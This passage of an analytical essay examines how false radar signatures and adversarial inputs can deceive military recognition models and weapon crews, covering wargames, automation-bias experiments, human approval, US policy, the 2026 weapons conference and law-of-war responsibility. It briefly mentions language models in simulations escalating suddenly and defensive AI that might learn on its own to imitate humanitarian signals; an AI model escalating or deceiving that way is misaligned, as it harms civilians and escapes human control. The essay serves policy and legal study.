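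The larger difficulty is that Geist's argument concerns deliberate first strikes, while the five premises describe a mistaken response. Deception could make a deliberate strike less likely but a mistaken response more likely. Another review, Insight Turkey's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, quotes his prediction that states will "seek security by impairing their adversaries' situational awareness". If a rival uses the same sensors to find missiles and to warn of attack, impairing one task may also impair the other. An abstract for the BISA (2026) conference of international relations scholars also argues that deception by generative AI undermines stability in a crisis because it makes signals harder to trust.

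Another argument, that deceiving a model is less violent than the alternatives, applies poorly to a phantom designed to draw fire. In their SAIPAS paper, Lemeire and colleagues call adversarial attacks attractive partly because they tend not to escalate into physical conflict, unlike attacks with explosives or directed energy. They say this to introduce their research, not as a finding. It is persuasive for the use they studied, making a recognition model mislabel a vehicle, because nobody is hurt and the other side may never notice.

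Fear of deception may also make leaders more careful. A commander who knows that contacts can be fake has a reason to wait for confirmation, and a government may decide not to automate a decision if an opponent could manipulate the inputs. This caution would make them less likely to believe a phantom and slower to respond to it. It is more useful to a country that has time to wait than to a ship with 50 seconds before impact.

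### What wargames have found

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes the wargame closest to this argument, which involved AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. To signal resolve, players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had. If governments did so by giving weapons more freedom to fire, their responses would be most automatic at the most dangerous point in a crisis.

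The RAND study was exploratory, and the researchers recommended running games with more scenarios. One game can show that a chain of events is possible, but not how often it would happen or whether players would have escalated anyway with slower weapons.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* used a stronger design, a randomised trial of crisis games run in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. The teams had different levels of knowledge about how far a rival had adopted AI. Varying the rival's AI capability had no observable effect on the players' strategy. But the trial did not test what players would do if a false contact deceived their own sensors.

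In the largest study, *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a game with 580 players in which cyberattacks could threaten nuclear command systems. Fear of cyber vulnerabilities created no immediate incentive to strike first, which supports the view that uncertainty can encourage restraint. But overconfidence in their own cyber weapons made players more aggressive, and vulnerability encouraged some to automate or delegate nuclear decisions. Fear of deception could have the same mixed effect, discouraging a deliberate first strike while making an accidental one more likely.

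Two other findings are easy to misapply to phantom attacks. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) cites a 2021 study in which heavily computerised wargames led to nuclear use more often, but the study concerned how analysts ran the games rather than how weapons worked. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises tests in which language models playing national decision-makers sometimes escalated suddenly, but none involved deceiving a sensor.

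A direct test of whether a phantom attack could escalate a crisis would give some teams a false radar contact and others none, and vary whether their weapons could fire without approval. It would also have to limit the opposing team's information to what its own sensors could detect, because an opponent who knew the first shot was a mistake might not retaliate.

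## What human oversight can and cannot catch

Requiring a person to approve each shot is a common proposal for preventing mistaken ones. This helps against a false radar signature only to the extent that the person can find out things the weapon can't. An operator who sees only the spoofed radar display is looking at the same false contact the weapon detected, often with a plausible speed and a label that shows no uncertainty, so approving the shot repeats the weapon's mistake.

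A person can catch a phantom target if they have independent evidence, time to examine it, the authority to refuse and a reason to doubt. The check can fail if even one of these is missing. The crew of the Vincennes had accurate data and their captain was free to hold fire, but they had under four minutes to decide and expected an attack.

### Independent evidence

Like a second sensor, a person helps only if the deception doesn't fool them along with the radar. What would expose the mistake depends on the kind of deception:

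| What has gone wrong | Evidence that could expose it |
|---|---|
| A jammer has created a phantom | A camera, or a radar somewhere else |
| A decoy has drawn attention | A close view of its shape, heat or behaviour |
| A real aircraft has the wrong label | Its flight path, radio calls or flight schedule |
| Someone has corrupted the target files | Records kept outside the system |

An adversarial signature may be easier for a person to catch than an ordinary phantom, because the deceiver optimised it to fool a network. Someone who looks at the radar image might recognise a truck that the network has labelled a missile launcher. But SAR images are hard to read without training, and an operator whose console displays only the label and a confidence score cannot check the image. Engineers could add the image to the display, but a crew tracking a hundred contacts would have little time to look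 at it.

People also know things that sensors don't measure. Petrov doubted the Soviet warning in 1983 because he knew how an attack would probably begin. Such background knowledge can be wrong, as it was on the Gettysburg.

### Time

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 36 kilometres away, flying straight at the ship at 900 metres per second. The missile will arrive in 40 seconds, but the crew can't spend all of that time deciding whether to fire. The radar measures the missile every four seconds and needs three contacts to form a track. The launcher takes two seconds to respond, the interceptor also averages 900 metres per second, and the captain wants to hit the missile at least 4.5 kilometres from the ship.

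| Step | Seconds used | Seconds since detection |
|---|---|---|
| Radar forms a track | 8 | 8 |
| Crew decides | 20 | 28 |
| Launcher responds | 2 | 30 |
| Interceptor flies 4.5 kilometres | 5 | 35 |
| Margin before the missile would reach the ship | 5 | 40 |

Twenty seconds may be enough to point a camera at the contact or make one radio call, but not to have a discussion. The crew also has that long only if it counts on the first interceptor hitting. To leave time for a second shot, including three seconds to tell whether the first has missed, the first interception must take place 25 seconds after detection, when the missile is 13.5 kilometres away. The launcher needs two seconds and the interceptor needs 15 to get there, so the crew must give the order eight seconds after detection, as soon as the track forms, with no time to decide.

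A missile that skims the waves gives even less warning because the Earth's curve hides it. If the radar antenna is 20 metres above the water and the missile flies at 4 metres, the radar can't detect the missile until it is about 27 kilometres away. The crew then has ten seconds for the single-shot decision.

A slow drone flying at 50 metres per second, roughly the speed of a propeller-driven Shahed, takes 12 minutes to cover the same 36 kilometres. After the other steps in the time budget, the crew has more than ten minutes to decide. In that time, they could ask another radar site, check flight plans and send an interceptor drone with a camera to look.

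A commander planning a strike on a depot or a bridge usually has even more time, because the target can't move. A mobile missile launcher falls in between, since it may drive away while staff check the image. In strikes on fixed targets, much of the time pressure comes from the number of targets staff try to process each day, which commanders can change.

Witnesses warned Congress about this kind of targeting in September 2026. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026) lists five witnesses for a hearing of the commission, which is a House of Representatives body. Targeted News Service dates the hearing to 16 September. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reported from Washington that day that witnesses had told Congress human approval might not be enough to keep AI-enabled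 decisions under human control. According to the Russian news site Lenta.ru, the article concludes that the question is whether the person deciding has enough time, information and authority to make a meaningful choice.

The commission's witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and included no serving commander. Their warning is expert argument rather than a measurement of how often operators approve bad targets. It is still serious, because when a staff has time to check a fixed target, a human approval that takes seconds adds nothing.

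### Authority to refuse

If a crew can't decide in time whether a radar contact is real, a weapon that needs approval for each shot won't fire, but one that fires unless someone stops it will. Requiring approval is therefore safer when the contact is a phantom but riskier for the ship when the missile is real.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a system that selects a lethal target from faulty sensor data before its operator can override it. They also note that some attack drones can switch between human-authorised and AI-executed modes during a mission. They argue that a label such as "human in the loop" is a poor guide to how such a weapon behaves.

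A remote operator also needs a working radio link to stop the weapon, and an opponent who can create false echoes may be able to jam that link too. Designers can make the weapon abandon its attack when it loses contact, but then the opponent can defeat it by jamming alone. If they let it continue, the weapon remains useful under jamming but loses human oversight when deception is most likely.

Rank and fear of blame can also discourage people from overriding the system. A junior operator may have the formal right to object but expect trouble for using it. Wrongly holding fire may lose the ship, while firing at a phantom over an empty sea wastes a missile, so caution and self-protection can both favour shooting. Petrov's superiors didn't reward him for being right, and he later said they had reprimanded him for failing to keep his log up to date.

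### Reason to doubt

Trusting the machine is usually sensible. Suppose a recognition model labels contacts as hostile or friendly and is right 99 per cent of the time, while an operator's own quick judgement is right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent and they disagree, the probability that the machine is right is

0.99 × 0.20 / (0.99 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 0.80) = 0.96

An operator who always deferred to the model would be right in 96 per cent of disagreements. If an enemy's deception cuts the model's accuracy to 50 per cent and leaves the operator's judgement unaffected, the model is right in only 20 per cent of disagreements, and deferring usually gives the wrong answer. The operator needs some sign that conditions have changed, such as a jamming alarm or a report that other crews have fired at nothing.

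Automation bias makes that change of attitude harder. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, an essay from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, describes how systems that lighten the mental workload also encourage people to hand over judgement they should keep. Experiments in simulated military tasks have found this effect, though it varies and does not always appear.

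In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman had 18 people match targets with units that could attack them, sometimes with a computer's help. Reliable help made them faster. When the computer recommended a wrong decision, their accuracy fell more if its recommendations had usually been right. With the more reliable system, wrong recommendations also reduced accuracy more than errors in a display that only organised the information. If the same is true of weapon crews, a very good recognition model could leave them less prepared for the occasional phantom that fools it.

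Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports a much larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and some then received a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected the answers.

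*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports two experiments with more than 500 people in all. Participants briefly saw images of possible targets, judged whether they were enemies or civilians, and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their judgement, which made them considerably less accurate than they had been alone.

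None of these experiments tested an experienced weapon crew against an opponent trying to deceive it. Horowitz and Kahn's sample represents the general public, and a trained air-defence officer might resist bad advice better or might have learned to follow it faster. The experiments are good evidence that people often defer to a machine, but they don't show how often a real crew would accept a phantom target. They also suggest that a short introduction to AI may do harm if it gives officers confidence without much understanding.

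### Patriot and Aegis

The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis have similar automation but give people different roles. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare them in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They attribute part of the difference to the organisations, since the Army relied more heavily on Patriot's automation while the Navy treated Aegis as support for human decisions. Scharre describes the Navy's methods in more detail in *Army of None*.

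| | Patriot in 2003 | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the crew | Monitor an automated system and intervene if it is wrong | Decide in advance how much automation each kind of threat requires |
| Rules for engagement | Broad classification rules built into the system | Rules that the commander can adapt to the mission and switch on or off |
| Emphasis in training | Fast reactions and trust in the system | Setting up the rules, testing them and knowing when to stop the system |

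An Aegis commander can require approval for each shot at aircraft while allowing automatic fire at fast missiles from a particular direction. The crew tests these settings before relying on them, and therefore makes many of its decisions hours before an attack, when there is still time to debate them. A separate control blocks firing, so someone can stop the system without first working out which setting is at fault.

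In 2003, Patriot's operators had to monitor a system that was nearly always right and step in within seconds when it was wrong. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the system for the US Army, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring, and the two shootdowns that year fit his argument.

The comparison doesn't prove that the Navy's approach is safer. The Vincennes and the Gettysburg were both Aegis ships, and on both, people chose to fire at aircraft they could have identified from the available information. Aegis practice may prevent a weapon from firing automatically at a phantom, but the crew can still make the same mistake. The two systems also face different threats. Patriot was built partly to stop ballistic missiles, which can leave even less time to respond than the missile in the example above.

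### Chinese writing on overruling AI

China's armed forces discuss the same weakness. As Singer and Graham recount in Defense One, the PLA's newspaper warned in April 2025 that commanders could become dependent on technology and amplify biases in a model's training data. It proposed training them to judge when to trust the AI and when to overrule it. Instructors would add deception to simulations and run war games in which officers practised spotting bad advice.

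Later commentary proposed having officers explain why they had overruled an algorithm, so that an instructor could tell a well-founded refusal from a lucky guess. Some training already included fakes, as when an air force drone regiment added real and false targets to its drills in August 2023 so that pilots had to tell them apart.

This approach addresses the reason to doubt more directly than a general instruction to stay alert. But an officer who has seen many fakes in training may reject a genuine warning, so the exercises would have to include enough real targets to penalize unnecessary refusals as well as misplaced trust. Singer and Graham describe articles, plans and drills, but give no figures on whether officers improved.

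Calls for human control also come from outside Western governments. In 2024, Chinese Lieutenant General He Lei argued for tight limits on AI in war and for leaving life-and-death decisions to people. His public position does not guarantee how a Chinese unit would act under attack.

### How much control people should keep

The simplest position is that a person should approve every lethal attack. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, calls for mandatory human verification of lethal actions, especially where civilians are likely to die, and for independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure. Case-by-case approval prevents a false contact from leading straight to a shot, but it does not ensure that the person approving the attack has the evidence needed to make a good decision.

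The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the laws of war, accepts some weapons that select targets themselves. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people. For the rest, it wants limits on the types of target, the area and duration of use, and the number of attacks. It also wants people to supervise these weapons and be able to switch them off. In August 2026, it issued a working paper on what a binding treaty should contain (ICRC, 2026).

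A limit on target type does little against deception, because a gun allowed to fire only at missiles will still fire at a convincing phantom missile. A limit on area works better if it keeps civilian and friendly aircraft out of reach, since a shot at a phantom is then less likely to hit one. A limit on the number of shots before a person must renew permission can stop a jammer from making the weapon use up its ammunition. It can also interrupt an exchange of fire between two automated forces, but the weapon might reach the limit in the middle of a real mass attack.

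Supporters of faster automation argue that if one side waits for approval and the other doesn't, the slower side may lose its ships before it has finished checking. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation favours legal limits, but its paper *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) accepts that AI can materially affect tactical outcomes by helping one force observe, decide and act before its opponent does.

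In testimony to the House Armed Services Committee in May, the Pentagon's AI chief, Stanley (2026), described Maven, which recommends targets, as technology designed to "amplify human judgment" and credited it with speeding up targeting in the Iran war. He reported that the number of users had quadrupled and daily AI data use had increased eightfold. Those figures measure how widely staff use the system, but not how often it was right. David Deptula, a retired general quoted by Task & Purpose, accepts AI that supports the people who find and attack targets, but objects to letting it control the whole process.

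A weapon system that halves the time between radar contact and firing also halves the time people have to notice that the target is a phantom. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* argues that the faster such integrated systems run, the harder it is for people to detect errors and correct course.

The time available suggests that the three positions suit different tasks. Requiring a person to approve every shot is hard to justify on a ship with ten seconds to stop a missile, where limits set in advance are more realistic. For a strike on a building, speed is a much weaker reason to skip approval, because an extra ten minutes will rarely decide the battle but may reveal that the target is false. The difficult cases fall between these two, such as a launcher that may soon fire or leave.

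### Directive 3000.09 and proposals in Congress

US policy is closest to supervised autonomy. The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". It also requires autonomous weapons to complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for more human input. Controls must be understandable to trained operators and give clear feedback about the system's status, but this helps operators judge the evidence for a target only if the designers also show where that evidence came from.

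The Pentagon directive's phrase about human judgment sets no minimum time for a decision and doesn't require a second source of information. Supporters value that flexibility because a Phalanx gun and a long-range missile need different controls. Critics object that it leaves too much to the Pentagon, which can also revise the directive without a vote in Congress. ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that federal law doesn't clearly prevent AI-enabled weapons from selecting and killing a person without real human control.

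The president ordered an update in June 2026, due by early September. No revised text appears to be public, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to current policy.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to software that plans missions or recommends targets. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that conventional planning has built-in checks because it involves many people with different expertise. An AI system may weigh the same factors, but its reasoning is almost impossible to follow. Replacing those planners could therefore remove independent evidence, even if a commander still signs the final order.

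A separate bipartisan bill, introduced in July, would make human oversight a legal requirement. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes it as covering any "intentionally lethal strike" and requiring meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker in the loop. The "or" could allow weapons that humans only supervise. The word "intentionally" could matter even more for radar deception, because a crew that fires at what it believes is an unmanned missile doesn't intend to kill anyone, even if the contact is really an airliner. Whether the bill would cover such a shot depends on how it defines the term.

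### What the 2026 treaty conference decided

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreement to negotiate a binding treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the 128 member states gave a group of experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument, but postponed deciding whether it would be legally binding.

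The convention works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. A majority of states wanted stronger rules, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account by a treaty supporter, reports that the wording changed a great deal during the final night. At about two in the morning, a text on the screen called for states to "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

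The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the result as a "significant step forward", given the consensus rule. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to a clear and immediate negotiating mandate. Both views are reasonable, because the experts now have a mandate to draft a text, but any state can still prevent it from becoming a binding protocol.

### Whether any rule requires testing against deception

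Of these rules and proposals, Directive 3000.09 comes closest to requiring tests against false radar signatures. Its 2023 text calls for realistic testing and training to ensure that weapons function as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Jamming and decoys are countermeasures, and the 2012 version listed jamming, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of failure. A tester could therefore insist on including phantoms and adversarial signatures. But the directive doesn't set a number of trials or a pass mark, or require testers to measure whether the operator catches the deception.

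International commitments are weaker. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, calls for rigorous testing and for training that reduces automation bias. It isn't legally binding and doesn't specifically require testing against deceptive inputs. The Geneva decision leaves the content of any future instrument to the experts. As Simmons-Edler and colleagues wrote in 2025, no binding standards govern how armed forces design, validate or deploy military AI.

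Testing only the recognition model would miss much of the problem. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), an article on AI-enabled targeting, argues that current model evaluations reveal little about how people use AI under stress, in a hierarchy and with little time, and that they do too little to measure overreliance. For example, a model might reject 95 per cent of phantoms in a laboratory, while the crew using it approves all of the remaining 5 per cent as targets.

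In a more useful test, a trained crew would work at its normal console while testers mixed false contacts with real ones, without saying which were which. The testers would vary the time available and whether the crew had a second sensor, and they would count both the real attackers the crew dismissed and the phantoms it accepted. They would need many trials. Even if crews rejected all 300 phantoms shown to them, the testers could be only 95 per cent confident that crews would accept fewer than about one in 100 phantoms of the same kind. An opponent who learned how the test worked would have good reason to design a different kind of phantom.

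## Who is responsible when a deceived weapon strikes

When a deceived weapon kills civilians, the fault may lie with the force that fired it, the force that created the false radar signature, or both. Most of the relevant rules come from *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (ICRC), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. States wrote it long before anyone could trick a recognition model, so lawyers disagree about how some of it applies.

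### Ruses, perfidy and precautions

Article 37 distinguishes lawful ruses from perfidy, which it forbids as a means of killing, injuring or capturing an opponent. A ruse misleads an opponent, or makes them act recklessly, without breaking any rule of the law of armed conflict. Camouflage, decoys and false information are the usual examples. Perfidy means leading an opponent to believe that the law protects someone, intending to betray that belief. Examples include pretending to surrender and pretending to be a civilian. Faking a bomber's radar signature is a ruse because nobody has a legal duty to spare a bomber, but disguising a real bomber as an airliner may be perfidy.

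Article 57 requires an attacking force to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, and to choose weapons and methods that reduce harm to civilians. Under the rule of proportionality, the force must hold back if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. It must also cancel an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. The treaty counts violence against an opponent as an attack even when it is defensive, so these duties also cover air defence.

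"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so a crew with ten seconds must make fewer checks than a staff with a day. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) describes the test as what a reasonable commander would do with the information actually or reasonably available. It adds that new ways to verify evidence change what is feasible. The paper is about faked images, but its reasoning also applies to radar. A crew with a working infrared camera and time to use it has a weaker excuse for firing at a phantom than a crew without one.

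Article 58 requires each side to protect civilians under its own control as far as feasible, for example by keeping military targets away from crowded areas. Article 57 requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, including jamming, even if the jamming is not an attack.

### Which states these rules bind

As of June 2025, 175 states, including Russia and China, had ratified the protocol, according to *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, while Israel, India and Turkey never signed.

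These states are still bound by customary law, the rules that states follow because they consider them obligatory. The ICRC's study of this law includes the distinction between ruses and perfidy, the duty to verify targets and both kinds of precaution. The United States disputes parts of the study, but its own military manual also calls for feasible precautions. It is also a party to the 1907 Hague rules, which allow ruses and forbid treacherous killing or wounding. The main disagreement over perfidy is about how much harm the ban covers, which the United States and Israel dispute, as White, Kwik and Velenczei note in Articles of War's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026).

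### Whether the deceiver is also an attacker

Tricking an enemy's weapon into hitting civilians might not count as an attack, because the deceiver fires nothing. The classification matters because only an attacker has to apply the proportionality rule, which requires weighing the civilian harm against the military gain. A deceiver who is not an attacker must still take constant care to spare civilians and must not aim operations at them.

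Kwik's *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024) treats this question most fully. He worries that each side could call the other the attacker, leaving nobody to take the precautions required of an attacker. In *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Articles of War, 2024), he imagines a force handing out toy turtles at a market. A pattern on the shells makes the enemy's sentry guns classify the toys as rifles, and the guns kill the villagers carrying them. Kwik considers this an attack by the people who handed out the turtles, because their purpose was to kill civilians.

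The harder case is a deceiver who expects civilian deaths without wanting them. The Oslo Manual, a 2020 restatement of the law by a group of experts, makes a hacker responsible for an enemy weapon if the hacker steers it to a chosen target or intends it to strike indiscriminately. Under the manual, a hacker who only foresees indiscriminate strikes may breach the duty of care, but the attacker's duties appear to stay with the weapon's owner. Kwik goes further, arguing that a deception is an attack if violent harm is reasonably foreseeable, even if the deceiver doesn't care who suffers it. One of his examples is making a weapon waste shots on hallucinated tanks when civilians are nearby. He argues that even a careful owner often can't detect such deception in time, so the person who can foresee the result must bear the duty to protect civilians.

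William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, takes a narrower view in *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (Articles of War, 2026), a reply to Kwik. He accepts that a force which takes complete control of a missile and uses it against its owner has probably become an attacker. But he finds it difficult to describe mere deflection as an attack, because the violent act is still the original launch. He compares deflection to a parry in fencing, in which the defender turns violence aside without choosing a new victim. He expects many cases between deflection and complete control to be hard to classify.

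Maxime Nijs, a researcher at Ghent University, agrees with Kwik in *Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting* (Articles of War, 2026). His example is a force that jams the satellite navigation of incoming drones, one of which then hits an apartment building. Lawyers already treat a cyber operation as an attack if it can reasonably be expected to kill, injure or destroy, and Nijs sees no reason to exempt jamming because the force cannot choose where the drones fall. He does not conclude that jamming is unlawful, since the force is attacking the drones, which are military targets. But the force must keep the expected civilian harm proportionate and consider shooting the drones down instead.

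A phantom fits the idea of a parry poorly because it causes a shot that nobody would otherwise have fired, whereas Boothby's defender turns aside a weapon already in flight. The argument for treating the deceiver as an attacker is therefore stronger for phantoms than for jamming. But the opponent still decides to shoot, and Kwik himself says that if a tank crew obeyed a fake radio order to fire on its own side, people would blame the crew. This objection is stronger when a person has examined the contact and approved the shot than when a weapon fires automatically.

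Kwik's test is also hard to apply in borderline cases, because it is unsettled how likely harm must be before it is "foreseeable". He thinks corrupted training data will meet the test less often, since whoever tampers with it may not know when or where the weapon will be used. Samuel White, a researcher in Singapore, writes in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that inputs designed to fool AI can be thought of as camouflage. That comparison suits a signature that hides a tank, but it works poorly for one that draws fire towards a town.

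### A phantom over empty sea

If a jammer creates a phantom missile over open water and a warship fires at it, the deceiver has used an ordinary ruse. The deception is also hard to call an attack if nobody is nearby to be hurt. Nijs counts the crash of a jammed drone as physical harm, and a lawyer might try to extend this to the wasted interceptor, but a successful interception would have used up that missile too. The deceiver still has to consider whether the area is really empty, because a missile that finds no target may lock on to a passing aircraft.

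In operations at sea or in the air, Article 57 requires the ship to take reasonable precautions against civilian losses. CCDCOE's *Scenario 27*, a set of worked legal examples from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, finds hints in legal writing and state practice that a failure to take precautions is a violation only if harm follows. On that reading, a crew that skips an obvious check and hits nothing has not broken the rule, but it may have if the shot kills passengers on an airliner.

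### A phantom that brings a missile down on a village

A phantom's position may cause the interceptor to fall on a village in the defender's territory. If the deceiver chose that position in order to hit the village, both Kwik and the Oslo Manual would treat this as an attack on civilians through the enemy's weapon. Such an attack is forbidden and may be a war crime.

If the deceiver only wanted the missile wasted but could foresee where it would land, the deceiver's duties depend on whether the deception counts as an attack, which is disputed. Kwik and Nijs would require the deceiver to weigh the likely deaths and look for a safer way to gain the same advantage. The Oslo Manual would probably require only constant care. The practical difference may be small if the phantom would work just as well over an empty field, since constant care would probably require moving it there. The difference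 is larger if only a phantom over the village would draw the missile.

The legal result also depends on whose civilians the missile hits. CCDCOE reasons that a force which diverts a missile onto its own population has not carried out an attack, because an attack must be against the adversary. That force may instead have violated Article 58 and its people's right to life. In *The redirection of attacks by defending forces* (2021), Tsvetelina van Benthem argues that sending a missile back at the enemy's population is an attack, even if the defender is trying to protect its own civilians. Article 58 requires only feasible protection, and she reads "feasible" as a way to avoid a conflict with the defender's other duties.

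The force that fires has not targeted the village, but it has to consider where its interceptor may fall. Nijs argues that a force need not count the harm caused by an opponent's separate attack on its weapons. This argument is of little help to the crew here, because the falling interceptor is a physical effect of its own shot. Doubt about the contact also reduces the military advantage of firing. Suppose a real missile would kill 100 people, the interceptor always works, and its debris is expected to kill one person. If the crew thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the contact is real, firing saves 30 lives on average. At 2 per cent it saves two, and the decision is much closer. The law provides no formula for this comparison, but the legal test is what the crew could reasonably have known when it fired.

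### An armed aircraft with an airliner's signature

An attacker might give a bomber the radar signature and transponder code of an airliner so that the defender holds fire. If the bomber then kills someone, this looks like a clear case of perfidy, since the attacker has feigned civilian status. If the bomber only gets past the defences and returns home, the attacker has still abused the protection given to civilians, but has not killed, injured or captured anyone, which a breach of Article 37 requires.

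The law is hard to apply when a deception fools only a machine. Article 37 refers to an adversary who is led "to believe" something, and in 2024 Kwik preferred to read this as a human adversary, because a machine only runs its program. By June 2026 he had co-written an article with White and Velenczei that takes the opposite view. They argue that a machine that holds fire on a person's behalf because of a signal of protected status has relied on that signal in the legally relevant sense. Otherwise, opponents could lawfully exploit an army's decision to program its weapons to spare ambulances and airliners. *Internet Attacks*, a 2001 paper, had already described it as perfidy to make enemy computers label American military targets as neutral.

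The later reading fits the purpose of the rule better, but it leaves a problem of intent. An attacker who optimises a signature until the enemy stops firing may never learn which label it produced. The label "bird" would make the signature camouflage, while "airliner" would suggest perfidy. Kwik thinks intent to abuse the law is easier to establish when the deceiver deliberately sought a protected label. The Asser Institute's *Can AI independently decide to commit wartime treachery?* (2025) describes the further complication that defensive AI might learn to imitate humanitarian organisations without anyone telling it to.

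A defender who has encountered one fake airliner signature still can't treat every airliner as a bomber. Each side keeps its duties to civilians even when the other breaks the rules, so the crew must do what is feasible to verify the next apparent airliner. If the crew mistakenly shoots down a real one, the deceiver may have made the error more likely, but the crew's responsibility still depends partly on its own checks.

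### An operator who ignores a known weakness

In the last case, engineers have warned that a certain kind of false signal fools the recognition model. The operator uses the model anyway, without the second sensor the engineers recommended, and the weapon hits a bus. The operator's carelessness doesn't reduce the deceiver's duties. If harm to civilians was foreseeable, the deceiver still counts as an attacker under Kwik's test.

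The firing force is in a much weaker position than in the other cases. Kwik would hold a weapon's owner responsible only for deceptions that the owner could foresee and identify, and this one was known. Boothby argues that the duty of constant care includes taking feasible steps to keep weapons robust against known interference. Nijs adds that using a weapon with an uncorrected weakness may amount to an indiscriminate attack. However, CCDCOE found no explicit state practice establishing a duty to protect missiles from hacking, so the argument still depends on how the treaty is interpreted.

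Article 36 also requires states to review whether the use of a new weapon would be lawful. An operator can normally rely on that review, but not after clear signs that the weapon is being fooled. If the warning reached headquarters but not the operator, or the second sensor was never delivered, most of the fault may lie with people above the operator.

### States, commanders and individuals

Three kinds of responsibility can follow from the same strike, and they require different proof.

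| Responsibility | What it requires | If the source of the false signal is unknown | If sensor records are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | An act by the state's forces that breaks one of its obligations | The firing state can still answer for its own shot, but the deceiving state may escape | Investigators may be unable to tell which checks were feasible |
| Commander | A breach by subordinates that the commander knew of, or had enough information to foresee, and failed to prevent or punish | Investigators cannot trace the deceiver's chain of command | Orders and written warnings may still show what the commander knew |
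| Individual | A criminal act with the required intent or knowledge | There is no suspect for the deception, and the operator can more easily plead an honest mistake | Doubt favours the accused |

State responsibility is the easiest to establish because it doesn't always depend on intent. On 7 May 2026, three Ukrainian drones crossed from Russia into Latvia, and one exploded at an oil storage site. Ukraine's foreign minister said Russia had deliberately diverted them with electronic warfare. Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* concludes that Russia violated Latvia's sovereignty whether or not it meant to. But the article argues that an unlawful use of force would require intent, or at least conscious disregard of a foreseeable result. It also raises the possibility that jamming left a drone relying on its onboard AI,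 which mistook the Latvian site for a Russian one.

A malfunction alone does not make a commander liable under command responsibility. A commander who fails to act on reports that a crew is firing without required checks may be liable, but if a careful crew was deceived, there was no breach for the commander to prevent or punish. A commander who orders an unlawful strike is directly responsible for that order.

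Crimes are even harder to prove. A grave breach of the protocol has to be wilful, and a crew that honestly mistook an airliner for a bomber did not intend to attack civilians. Van Benthem and Schmitt (2026), in *Drones over Europe*, include this kind of mistake among the ways a state can cause unintended harm. The operator who ignored the warning is closer to criminal liability, though international courts have disagreed on whether recklessness is enough. Boothby asks whether it makes sense to apply criminal law at all if one side's AI picked the target and the other side's AI interfered with it.

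An investigation may also fail to separate the two sides' contributions. In one of CCDCOE's examples, two states struggle for control of a missile, and nobody can establish which of them controlled it at the last moment the crash could have been prevented. The Oslo Manual says that it may be impossible to attribute responsibility to either state in such a contest. According to CCDCOE, however, a state that could predict the danger of interfering may bear some responsibility even if it never gained control.

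### What a force would have to record

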